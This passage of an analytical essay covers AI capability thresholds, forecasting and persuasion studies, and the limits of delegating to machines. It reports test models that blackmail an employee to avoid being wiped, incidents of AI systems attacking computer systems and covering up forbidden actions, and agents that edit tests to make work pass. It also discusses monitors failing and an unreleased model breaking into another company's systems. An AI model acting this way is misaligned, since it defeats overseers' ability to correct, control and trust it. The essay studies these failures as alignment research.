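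Parity could mean that the machines have reached the limit that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, or that they are still improving and will overtake people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, offers some support for the first explanation. On some questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying the price, and none clearly beat it. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The best people, the best machines and the market are all about equally accurate, so there may be little accuracy left to gain.

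It is too early to be confident of this. The bots improved rapidly over a year, and there is no obvious reason for them to stop at the human level. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to tell whether they are slowing down. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville believed that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he judges that they are close, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI has clearly beaten a strong human team. It would fail if the bots won the next few contests by a wide margin.

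### Has AI overtaken people at persuasion?

Persuasion matters more directly to the argument about actuators, because it would let a system that produces only text act through its readers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, which was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

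Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was small when the promoted answer was right (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger when it was wrong (45.7% against 35.4%). Claude's advantage shrank over the course of the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not fade in this way. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction.

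A wrong answer cost the quiz takers money, so this was a mild test of persuading people against their own interests, and Claude did better than the human persuaders. But the stakes were low, and someone who can be talked into a wrong answer on a quiz might still refuse to hand over their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised earlier persuasion tests for asking people to give up little or nothing. Their prediction is also about trained persuaders, and the human persuaders here were ordinary participants.

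Other experiments have had different results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the existing comparisons and found no overall difference between AI and people, with an average gap of only 0.02 standard deviations. The choice of model, the subject and the design of the conversation together accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, although this estimate is based on few studies. AI may therefore be much more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. The models tested are also now at least a year old. No one has yet measured a lead for AI in persuasion or forecasting comparable to the one machines have in chess.

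### Power depends on who else has it

Even a clear win over ten forecasters would fall far short of what Bostrom calls a superpower. *Superintelligence 8* explains that he uses the word only for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. So at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. For example, if we could measure research ability in units, and one AI had 60 while everyone else together had 40, that AI would have the superpower. Nobody else could also have it, because they would have to exceed a total that included the first AI's 60.

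If three rival systems had 40, 35 and 25 units, none of them would have the superpower, even if all three were far beyond any human researcher. Doubling the ability of all three would not change that. So a system can be a superintelligence, which is defined by comparison with people, and still have no superpowers. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tools is strongest here, because the rest of civilisation includes everyone who uses other AI systems. The standard for a superpower therefore rises as AI spreads.

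When a system has rivals, what it could achieve unopposed also differs from what it can guarantee whatever they do. Suppose one superintelligence wants to dam a river and another wants it to run free. Either could get its way if the other did not exist, so both outcomes are within the indirect reach of both systems if they are unopposed. Each system can guarantee far fewer outcomes. The two cannot both guarantee what they want, and perhaps neither can. So if "achieve" means "guarantee", the claim that a superintelligence could achieve anything cannot be true of both.

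Being more intelligent than a rival does not always help. A child who has learned noughts and crosses properly can force a draw against any opponent, including a superintelligence. A superintelligence also cannot decipher a letter by calculation alone if it was encrypted with a single-use random key. In chess, by contrast, extra skill keeps helping, and the best human players have no realistic chance against the best machines.

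Real conflicts mix both kinds of contest, and nobody knows how much intelligence beyond the human level helps in them. For a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, the most important contests would have to be more like chess. Hacking might be like chess, because an attacker who looks harder can keep finding flaws that a defender has missed. But if forecasters, bots and markets have all reached the same limit in predicting elections, greater intelligence might not improve those predictions much.

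## If a machine can achieve something, can the people who delegate to it?

Suppose a superintelligence has no rivals, good actuators and plenty of time, and is able to cure a certain disease. People who ask it for a cure may still not get one, because it may refuse or do something other than what they asked, just as a locksmith who is able to open your front door may refuse to come or may open your neighbour's door instead.

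### Why ability does not carry over

A machine can bring about a result p if at least one plan open to it would lead to p. People can bring about p *through* the machine only if something they can say or do would make it carry out such a plan. The second claim is much stronger, as an imaginary clinic shows. The clinic's machine has three plans for a patient with a painful tumour: remove the tumour, block the nerves that carry the pain, or alter the scanner images.

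| What the clinic asks for | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| "Stop the pain" | Blocks the nerves |
| "Make the next scan clear" | Alters the images |
| "Cure the tumour" | Alters the images |

The clinic trained its machine by rewarding clear scans, so the last two requests have the same effect. A cure is within the machine's direct reach, because removing the tumour is one of its plans, but none of the three requests leads to a cure. Perhaps some other wording would, but the clinic can't use a wording it doesn't know, just as someone without the combination can't open a safe even though some sequence of turns would open it.

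The argument for equal reach doesn't account for this gap, because it counts everything that any system in a chain of creation can do, whether or not the system does it. The clinic and its machine could therefore have the same indirect reach even if the patient stays ill.

Four conditions would close the gap:

1. The machine pursues what people asked for.
2. What they asked for is what they want.
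3. They can check the result.
4. The aim survives being achieved by someone or something else.

In a longer chain, the first condition has to hold at every link, because each machine passes the aim on to the next. Small chances of losing the aim therefore build up along the chain, as do small chances of failing to create the next machine.

### Does the machine pursue what people asked for?

Good's forecast depended on a docile machine, and developers now have some evidence about how to train one. In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with access to company emails learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

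Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models was almost entirely chats, whereas the test gave the model tools and left it to act. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. As evidence, they report that Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

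They then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, on average, in three tests that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
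| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 29 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little until they included the reasons for it. The advice gave the most surprising result, because it never shows an AI facing its own dilemma. It worked as well as the best of the other materials with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it also did best in a broader automated audit.

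Training on examples similar to the tests did not bring the same improvement on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such examples, almost never blackmails anyone in the test, but it misbehaves much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A low score can therefore mean that a model has become more trustworthy, or only that training has removed the one behavior that the test measures.

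Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories were not about blackmail. In similar experiments, the benefits lasted through later training. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

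Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), the head of a different team at Anthropic, was less encouraging. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they had done that were not allowed.

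The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey describes how training often turns out in practice, while Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over surprisingly well in experiments on older models. They also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations. So the first condition probably holds for most of what people ask of today's models, but nobody can say exactly where it stops holding.

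Success with current models is also limited evidence about a superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, gives a reason to treat the two differently. Developers can test a system freely only in situations where it could not succeed in going rogue, and must then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to "dangerous inputs", where it could succeed. Anthropic was able to correct the problem when its training on chats did not carry over to agents with tools, but a failure on a dangerous input might leave nobody able to correct anything.

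### Is what people ask for what they want?

A machine can do exactly what someone asked and still do something nobody wanted. In August 2026, an AI agent got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's bookings. *AIs as Modern Genies*, by Schneier and Raghavan, compares such agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes exactly as worded.

More careful wording is only a limited remedy. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, point out that a friend who fetches you a coffee will not bring raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, though you never ruled out either. They borrow another example from a book on AI by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone who wants a drink asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is truthfully told that there is, but the water is in the cells of an aubergine.

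Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring how far an agent's actions depart from what its user meant, and calling the result the genie coefficient. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a way to build tests of this kind. A language model drafts a scenario and, if an agent passes, makes it harder, for example by hiding a constraint that the agent can discover only by looking around before it acts.

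The best-known argument that no list of instructions could be complete comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device containing a small time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on what has just happened. Suppose you toss a coin with the pump set to reset time 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails. Heads then stands 1% of the time and tails 99% of the time, so the odds of seeing tails rise from even to 99 to 1.

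Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You can't give the pump instructions in English, but its scanner can recognise her from a photograph. You set it so that the further she gets from the centre of the building, the less likely time is to reset. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air, away from the centre of the building.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a firefighter will carry her 20 metres away, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that an explosion will throw her 200 metres. If the pump lets one future in a billion stand at 20 metres and one in a thousand at 200 metres, the weights are:

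- rescue: 1/100 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹¹
- explosion: 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁷

The explosion started out a hundred times less likely than the rescue. The pump made it ten thousand times more likely, without any malice, because you asked for distance and an explosion produces more of it.

The pump also has a "Regret Button" that almost always resets time when pressed. The button does not help here, because a burning beam falls on the user and kills them before they can reach it. It was meant to detect regret but detects only presses, and a dead user is as unlikely to press it as a satisfied one.

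You could add a rule against explosions, but then your mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You would never finish adding such rules, because your wish depends on almost everything else you care about. You want your mother to be alive, healthy, not traumatised, and still in touch with her friends. You would accept the death of the family dog if that were needed to rescue her, but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

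He distinguishes three kinds of genie. You can safely ask the first kind for whatever you ought to be wishing for, and leave it to work out what that is. No wish is safe with the second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump. The third kind, which is not very powerful or intelligent, qualifies his conclusion considerably. If the pump could only lock and unlock doors, asking for distance would be much safer, because none of its options would involve an explosion. The same request becomes more dangerous as the machine gains more ways to fulfil it, and a superintelligence would have more ways than anyone could think of in advance.

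An obvious objection today is that language models already know that people don't want their mothers blown up. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky replied that he never argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and that the essay is about the complexity of the values people would need it to *have*. Still, if a machine has learned what people usually mean, nobody has to write all of it down. People would only have to make the machine act on what it has learned, which is the first condition again. So better language models have made the second condition easier to meet, but only for machines that already meet the first.

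In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen agrees that nobody could program a complicated goal in advance, and he counts even making paperclips as complicated. Someone would have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, and whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long or if nobody will be left to use them. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would therefore have to learn its final goals. It would do this by making its beliefs and aims fit together, and he thinks this kind of reasoning would probably lead it towards ethics.

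Petersen acknowledges that a thoroughly consistent agent could apparently still want to maximise suffering, but he thinks any superintelligence would have further beliefs that rule this out. Even if he is right, behaving ethically is different from doing what one's owner wants. A superintelligence that reasoned its way to ethics might refuse many requests. That could be very good for the world, but the people who made those requests would not get what they asked for.

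### The risk of wishing unwisely

Suppose that both conditions hold as well as anyone could hope. Bostrom uses "genie" for a system that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. *Superintelligence 15*, from the same online reading group, summarises his point that a good genie would follow its user's intentions instead of the exact words (p. 149). The genie could also describe its plan before acting. With that preview, the user of the Outcome Pump would have read about the explosion and cancelled the request.

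Bostrom points out that even a fully reliable genie would leave people at risk of wishing unwisely. An accurate preview of the outcome would lead people to reject a badly worded wish, but they could still approve an unwise one. For example, the people of a town might ask to be content for the rest of their lives. The preview correctly shows everyone feeling content, and they confirm the wish. Afterwards, nobody minds injustice, misses the dead or wants to learn anything. Nobody regrets the wish either, because it removed whatever would have made them regret it.

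A preview also has to leave things out. If a plan affects millions of people over a century, the genie's users could read only a tiny part of a full description, so the genie would have to choose which part to show them. It could choose well only if it knew what they would care about, including things they had never considered.

A reliable genie is equally reliable for a cruel or foolish owner. When one person's wish determines what happens to everybody else, "we can achieve it" may be true of the owner and false of nearly everyone alive. (People could also ask the machine what they ought to wish for, which raises problems of its own.)

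The worst case would be an unwise wish that nobody could undo. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) lists "flawed realization" as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". People would then have nearly every useful capability that physics allows, but hardly anything worth having would come of it.

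### Can anyone check the result?

Anyone who doubts that a machine meets the first two conditions can try to judge its work directly. This works best in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, such as OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture. A proof that passes is equally good whether its author is honest, careless or malicious. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, but they can do this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

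Advice that nobody can test is at the other extreme. Suppose a superintelligence recommends a new constitution for a country and predicts that it will keep the peace for 200 years. Nobody can run the 200 years twice, with and without the constitution. Its reasons for the recommendation may be too long or too unfamiliar for anyone to follow. By the time events showed that the advice was bad, it would be too late to reject it.

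Most requests fall between these two. A drug trial gives a fairly clear answer but takes years. Tests can check software in seconds, but an agent that has to make the software pass might edit the tests instead.

Chance errors and errors that a machine has learned to hide need different checks. Suppose that 90% of a machine's answers are right, and that a reviewer accepts every right answer and catches 95% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer accepts 900 right ones and five wrong ones, so 99.4% of the accepted answers are right. This holds only if the reviewer keeps catching 95% of the mistakes. If training has rewarded the machine for getting answers accepted, its remaining mistakes may be mostly the kind that this reviewer misses. All 100 wrong answers could then get through, and only 90% of the accepted answers would be right, the same as without a review.

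*The Two Genie Game* (2026) formally models this problem with two genies. One, Westly, has learned in training to maximise the wisher's *belief* that it has granted the wish. The other, Eastly, looks for possible harms before it acts and may change or refuse the wish. In the model, Eastly can do less harm in the long run and still seem less useful. People who choose by how satisfied they feel may well choose Westly.

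AI can help with checking, but again mostly where a good test already exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods worked on separate tests and larger models, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure. They cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. Many questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence are of that kind.

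People can watch how a machine reaches its answer instead of checking the answer. Many AI models write out their reasoning, and people or other models can read it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly.

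*Returning to ARC*, an essay about alignment research, expects methods of monitoring and control to break down once people with only untrusted advice can no longer recognise malicious behaviour, even if someone points it out. The essay says nobody knows when this will happen, but considers it plausible that all these methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

People do rely on advice they cannot check. Most patients cannot judge a surgeon's decisions, but they can find out how earlier patients fared. A machine could earn trust in the same way, but only on questions whose answers eventually become known. Even then, a good record on minor questions might not carry over to a decision that gave the machine real power. If a machine meets the first two conditions, people will get what they want whether or not they can check it. The third condition then affects only whether they know they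 have got it, but if nobody can reverse the decision, they need to know before they act.

### Aims that nobody else can achieve for you

The first three conditions concern the machine and the people who use it, while the fourth concerns the aim itself. A helicopter can put you on top of a mountain, but it cannot climb the mountain for you. Someone else can bring about p if p is "you are at the summit", but only you can if p is "you climbed to the summit".

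The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm apply this to jobs in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). On their account, a result is more of an achievement if it is valuable, if it comes from a person's skill instead of luck, and if the person freely put in effort or gave something up for it. A person who presses a button and receives a cure has a valuable result but has hardly done anything. They call this difference an achievement gap. A team can share an achievement, so a scientist who does much of the work alongside an AI may deserve real credit, but the scientist's share shrinks as the machine takes over more of the difficult parts.

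Understanding is similar. A machine can find a proof and explain it to you, but you have not understood the proof until you can follow it yourself.

Consent and promises also depend on who acts. If you promise to visit a friend in hospital, sending a robot with flowers does not keep the promise. You can authorise a lawyer to sign a contract for you, but the authorisation must ultimately come from you. A persuasive enough machine might get anybody to say yes to anything, but if it did so by deceiving or manipulating them, they would not have consented, even if they showed every sign of agreement.

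There are other goods that not everybody can have at once. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch describes positional goods, whose value depends on how much one has compared with other people. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better", he writes. Suppose 100 people apply for one job and one of them has an AI tutor. The tutor may well get that person the job. If all 100 have the same tutor, 99 of them still go without, and all of them have spent time studying. Delegating could have got any one of them the job, but not all of them. Likewise, even a superintelligence that made everyone rich could not make everyone richer than average.

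Finally, some states can come about as side effects of doing something else, but not through a direct and deliberate attempt to produce them. The philosopher Jon Elster calls these "states that are essentially by-products" in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, someone who makes an effort to be spontaneous is not being spontaneous, and an obvious attempt to impress rarely impresses anyone.

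Delegation sometimes helps here, because the obstacle is often the person's own effort. You cannot plan a surprise party for yourself, but you can tell a friend that you would love one some day. A good host can relax a shy guest who could never have relaxed alone. But delegation fails when the state you want has to be a response to what you are actually like. If a machine arranged for your colleagues to admire you, they would be admiring qualities you don't have.

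### Could the machine arrange the conditions instead?

A natural reply is that a machine could help with all of these aims without achieving them for anyone. It could train the climber, forecast the weather, and otherwise not intervene. It could give people accurate information and plenty of time to decide whether to consent. It could create thousands of contests so many more people could win one.

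Games show that people can value doing something themselves even when an easier way exists. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they hit it with clubs because otherwise they would not be playing golf. Chess machines have been better than every human player for decades, yet people still play chess and admire human champions.

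In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers how far this reply can be taken. He imagines a "solved world" that has both technological maturity and good government. Bostrom argues that machines could remove much of the practical reason even for the activities people often assume would fill our time if machines did all the work, such as exercise, learning and bringing up children. A drug could keep people as fit as exercise does, and a direct change to the brain could replace years of study. He calls this deep redundancy, whereas shallow redundancy would mean only that people no longer had jobs.

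He still thinks much would be left. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could take on artificial purposes, which are goals they set themselves that by definition require their own effort. They could also give purposes to one another. If a friend would be pleased only by a song you wrote without help, you can't please them by having a machine write it. Traditions and personal ties could supply many such purposes.

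Whether this is enough depends partly on why achievements matter. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that much of their value comes from overcoming difficulty. If so, a hard climb could be worth nearly as much in a solved world as it is now, provided the machine did not help. People who think an achievement matters mainly because someone needed the result will be less satisfied. A doctor who wants to be the one to cure a disease can do so only while it has no cure. The machine could withhold its cure to give the doctor a chance, but patients would suffer for longer.

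## Which capability thresholds matter, and has humanity passed the main one?

Bostrom's argument for equal reach applies only to systems that start with enough capability, and he thinks humanity already has enough. A system above the right threshold can develop the abilities it lacks, so extra capability at the start changes only how soon it can achieve its goals. Below the threshold, extra capability can also change which goals it can ever achieve. The threshold is rather like escape velocity. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket that leaves the Earth at just over 11.2 kilometres a second never falls back, and one that leaves at 15 gets away sooner, but one that leaves at 10 comes down again.

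This holds only without competition. If two systems want the same prize, arriving sooner may decide who gets it, so other thresholds matter too.

### Five thresholds that measure different things

| Threshold | Standard of comparison | What changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | A typical adult with the tools of a rich country in 2014 | The takeoff towards superintelligence begins |
| Crossover | Everyone else's work on improving the system | The system's own work drives most of its improvement |
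| Civilisation baseline | The combined intellectual ability of humanity in 2014 | The system can outthink all those people together |
| Decisive strategic advantage | All rivals at the time | The leader could dominate the world |
| Wise-singleton sustainability threshold | Natural obstacles, with no opponents | A patient and careful system could settle much of the accessible universe |

Bostrom ties the human and civilisation baselines to 2014 so that they stay fixed even if people become more capable (pp. 62–63). The crossover can move because it depends on how hard other people are working (p. 75). Suppose an AI contributes 60 units of useful work to its own improvement, its developers 30 and the rest of the world 20. The AI's 60 exceeds the others' 50, so it has passed the crossover. If the rest of the world then doubled its effort to 40, the others' total would rise to 70, and the AI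 would fall below the crossover without having changed.

In one of Bostrom's examples (p. 76), a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people do nearly all the work of improving it. Once the system contributes as much of that work as people do, which is the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Bostrom assumes that improvement keeps getting easier as the system grows more capable, and he offers the example only as an illustration.

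Such a pace could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom finds that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead (p. 79). On the growth path in his example, a rival one year behind would have grown only about 1.7-fold when the leader had grown a thousandfold. If the same growth took several decades, a one-year lead would matter much less.

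A system can pass one of these thresholds without passing the others. An AI that few people were working on could pass the crossover while still far less capable than humanity as a whole. Three rival systems could each exceed the civilisation baseline without any being able to dominate the other two. A decisive strategic advantage might not require AI. Bostrom considers whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to create a singleton, though with almost unthinkable harm (p. 89).

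### The ability that could bring the rest

AI research stands out because, on Bostrom's account, a system that excels at it could use it to acquire every other intellectual ability (p. 92). Other starting points might also work, such as a system with brilliant strategic skills that arranges for human researchers to concentrate on improving it (p. 95). But that system would need the researchers' cooperation, whereas one that can do AI research could build a more capable system itself.

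Bostrom is unsure whether a system could have one such ability for long without the others (p. 93). Perhaps nobody can build a system that excels at AI research without giving it broad general intelligence. If so, the other abilities would arrive at about the same time, and skill at AI research would be less distinctive as a warning sign.

### How companies define their AI-research thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both watch for this ability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI.

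For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research ability. Its practical reasons are that AI systems are probably strongest in this field and that their abilities there are easier to assess. It also argues, much as Bostrom does, that faster AI research could by itself quickly bring on all the other dangers in the policy, such as new chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

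1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has doubled its pace, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI has taken over research work, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace is a high bar because it means making two years' gains in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace. The fourfold rise in productivity that its engineers estimated in a survey therefore does not show that its models have met the threshold.

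OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks AI self-improvement because much faster research could outrun the company's oversight and put human control at risk. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains this for several months. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

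In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model may have reached the critical level for cybersecurity.

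Bostrom's equation for the crossover can be used to roughly compare the two companies' speed tests. It adds a system's own work to other people's, and if improvement gets neither harder nor easier, the pace is proportional to the total. An AI that doubles the pace therefore contributes as much as everyone else combined, which puts it at the crossover. An AI that makes progress five times as fast contributes four-fifths of the total. So AI would meet Anthropic's test at about the crossover and OpenAI's well after it. The comparison is crude because people and AI systems don't work separately. An engineer who directs ten agents, for example, affects how much all ten achieve.

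*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that OpenAI's threshold would come too late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace, waiting three months for confirmation would allow 15 months' worth of progress. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for never explaining what would count as a superhuman research scientist and for deciding for itself whether a model has reached the threshold. Outside groups helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Anthropic plans to have at least one independent outside expert review its risk reports, though even an outsider might struggle to tell how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from extra chips.

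An article in Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents put in about three-quarters of all workdays. But workdays are a poor measure of who drives progress. People may still be responsible for most of the improvement if they choose what to try while agents do routine tasks.

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, OpenAI says it aims to find ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". People could do so even after the crossover, since they could still make the decisions while doing only a small share of the work. But they would understand less of what they were deciding about.

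A threshold is useful only if passing it changes what a company does. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the AI-research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong case that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind that case and could tamper with the evidence.

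OpenAI has also proposed limits on capability itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the proposal does not specify the first limit.

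Any such limit would also have to cover a model's successors. A model just below the limit might be a good enough researcher to design another model far above it. Its indirect reach would then exceed the limit even though its direct reach did not.

### The threshold that humanity may have passed

The company thresholds are warning signs for developers, while Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold concerns a civilisation's whole future. A set of capabilities exceeds it if and only if a system that had them could "colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe", provided it was patient, understood existential risks, and faced no intelligent opposition or competition (p. 100).

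Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a political structure that is sufficiently coordinated internally and has no external opponents. He calls it wise if it is patient and understands existential risks well enough to give the distant future substantial "well-directed concern".

A civilisation can exceed this threshold without being wise or a singleton, because the threshold depends only on what its abilities would let it do if it were both. Similarly, a piano is good enough for a concerto if a good pianist could play one on it, even if nobody in the house can play.

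Bostrom illustrates the idea with a diagram of capability over time for an imaginary wise singleton (p. 101). Three horizontal lines mark levels of capability:

- **Short-term viability** is the lowest. A species below it, perhaps because too few individuals are left, soon dies out.
- **Singleton sustainability** is the threshold itself. Between viability and sustainability, a singleton may be unlucky and go extinct, or lucky and climb above the threshold.
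- **The cosmic endowment** is at the top, and represents everything that the accessible universe could provide. A wise singleton above the sustainability threshold will "almost certainly continue to gain in capability" until it reaches some extremely high level.

The diagram therefore has two end states, extinction and astronomical capability. Bostrom adds that the viability and sustainability thresholds may be quite close together on a natural scale, such as the logarithm of the population that a level of capability could support (p. 278). On that scale, an increase from a thousand people to ten thousand is as large as one from a billion to ten billion. If the gap is small, a wise singleton that can survive the near future already has nearly all the capability it needs.

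Bostrom thinks present-day humanity has more than enough capability to pass the main threshold (p. 103). A wise singleton with today's technology could begin with improvements that seem fairly safe, such as better education, information technology and ways of making decisions together. It could use these to review its options very thoroughly. Only then would it develop more dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence, checking carefully before each step. In his view, humanity is separated from this future "merely" by being neither a singleton nor wise.

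Going slowly would cost such a singleton almost none of the galaxies it could reach.

Bostrom suggests that our species passed the threshold soon after it evolved (p. 104). Twenty thousand years ago, people had stone axes, bone tools, spear-throwers and fire, and perhaps already had an excellent chance of surviving to the present. A wise singleton that understood evolution could also have slowly raised its collective intelligence through selective breeding (p. 279). He admits "something queer" about this example, since no singleton could realistically have formed at the time, let alone a wise one.

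### Are natural risks small enough?

A singleton that postpones dangerous technologies still faces asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics while it waits. Bostrom's argument therefore holds only if natural risks are small. He also assumes that no extraterrestrial civilisation will interfere and that we are not living in a computer simulation (p. 278).

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimate how high the yearly risk of natural extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%, so the risk is probably below this rate too. Using the longer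 record of the genus *Homo*, they find that the risk is likely below 1 in 870,000 a year.

The table shows the chance of surviving natural hazards if the risk is the same every year.

| Annual risk | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 93% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99% | 89% | 32% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

How well Bostrom's premise holds up depends on how long the singleton would need, which nobody knows. If it needed 1,000 years, its chances would be good even at the highest risk in the table. If it needed 10,000, its chances could be as low as 49%, which is too low to fit the reliable course he describes.

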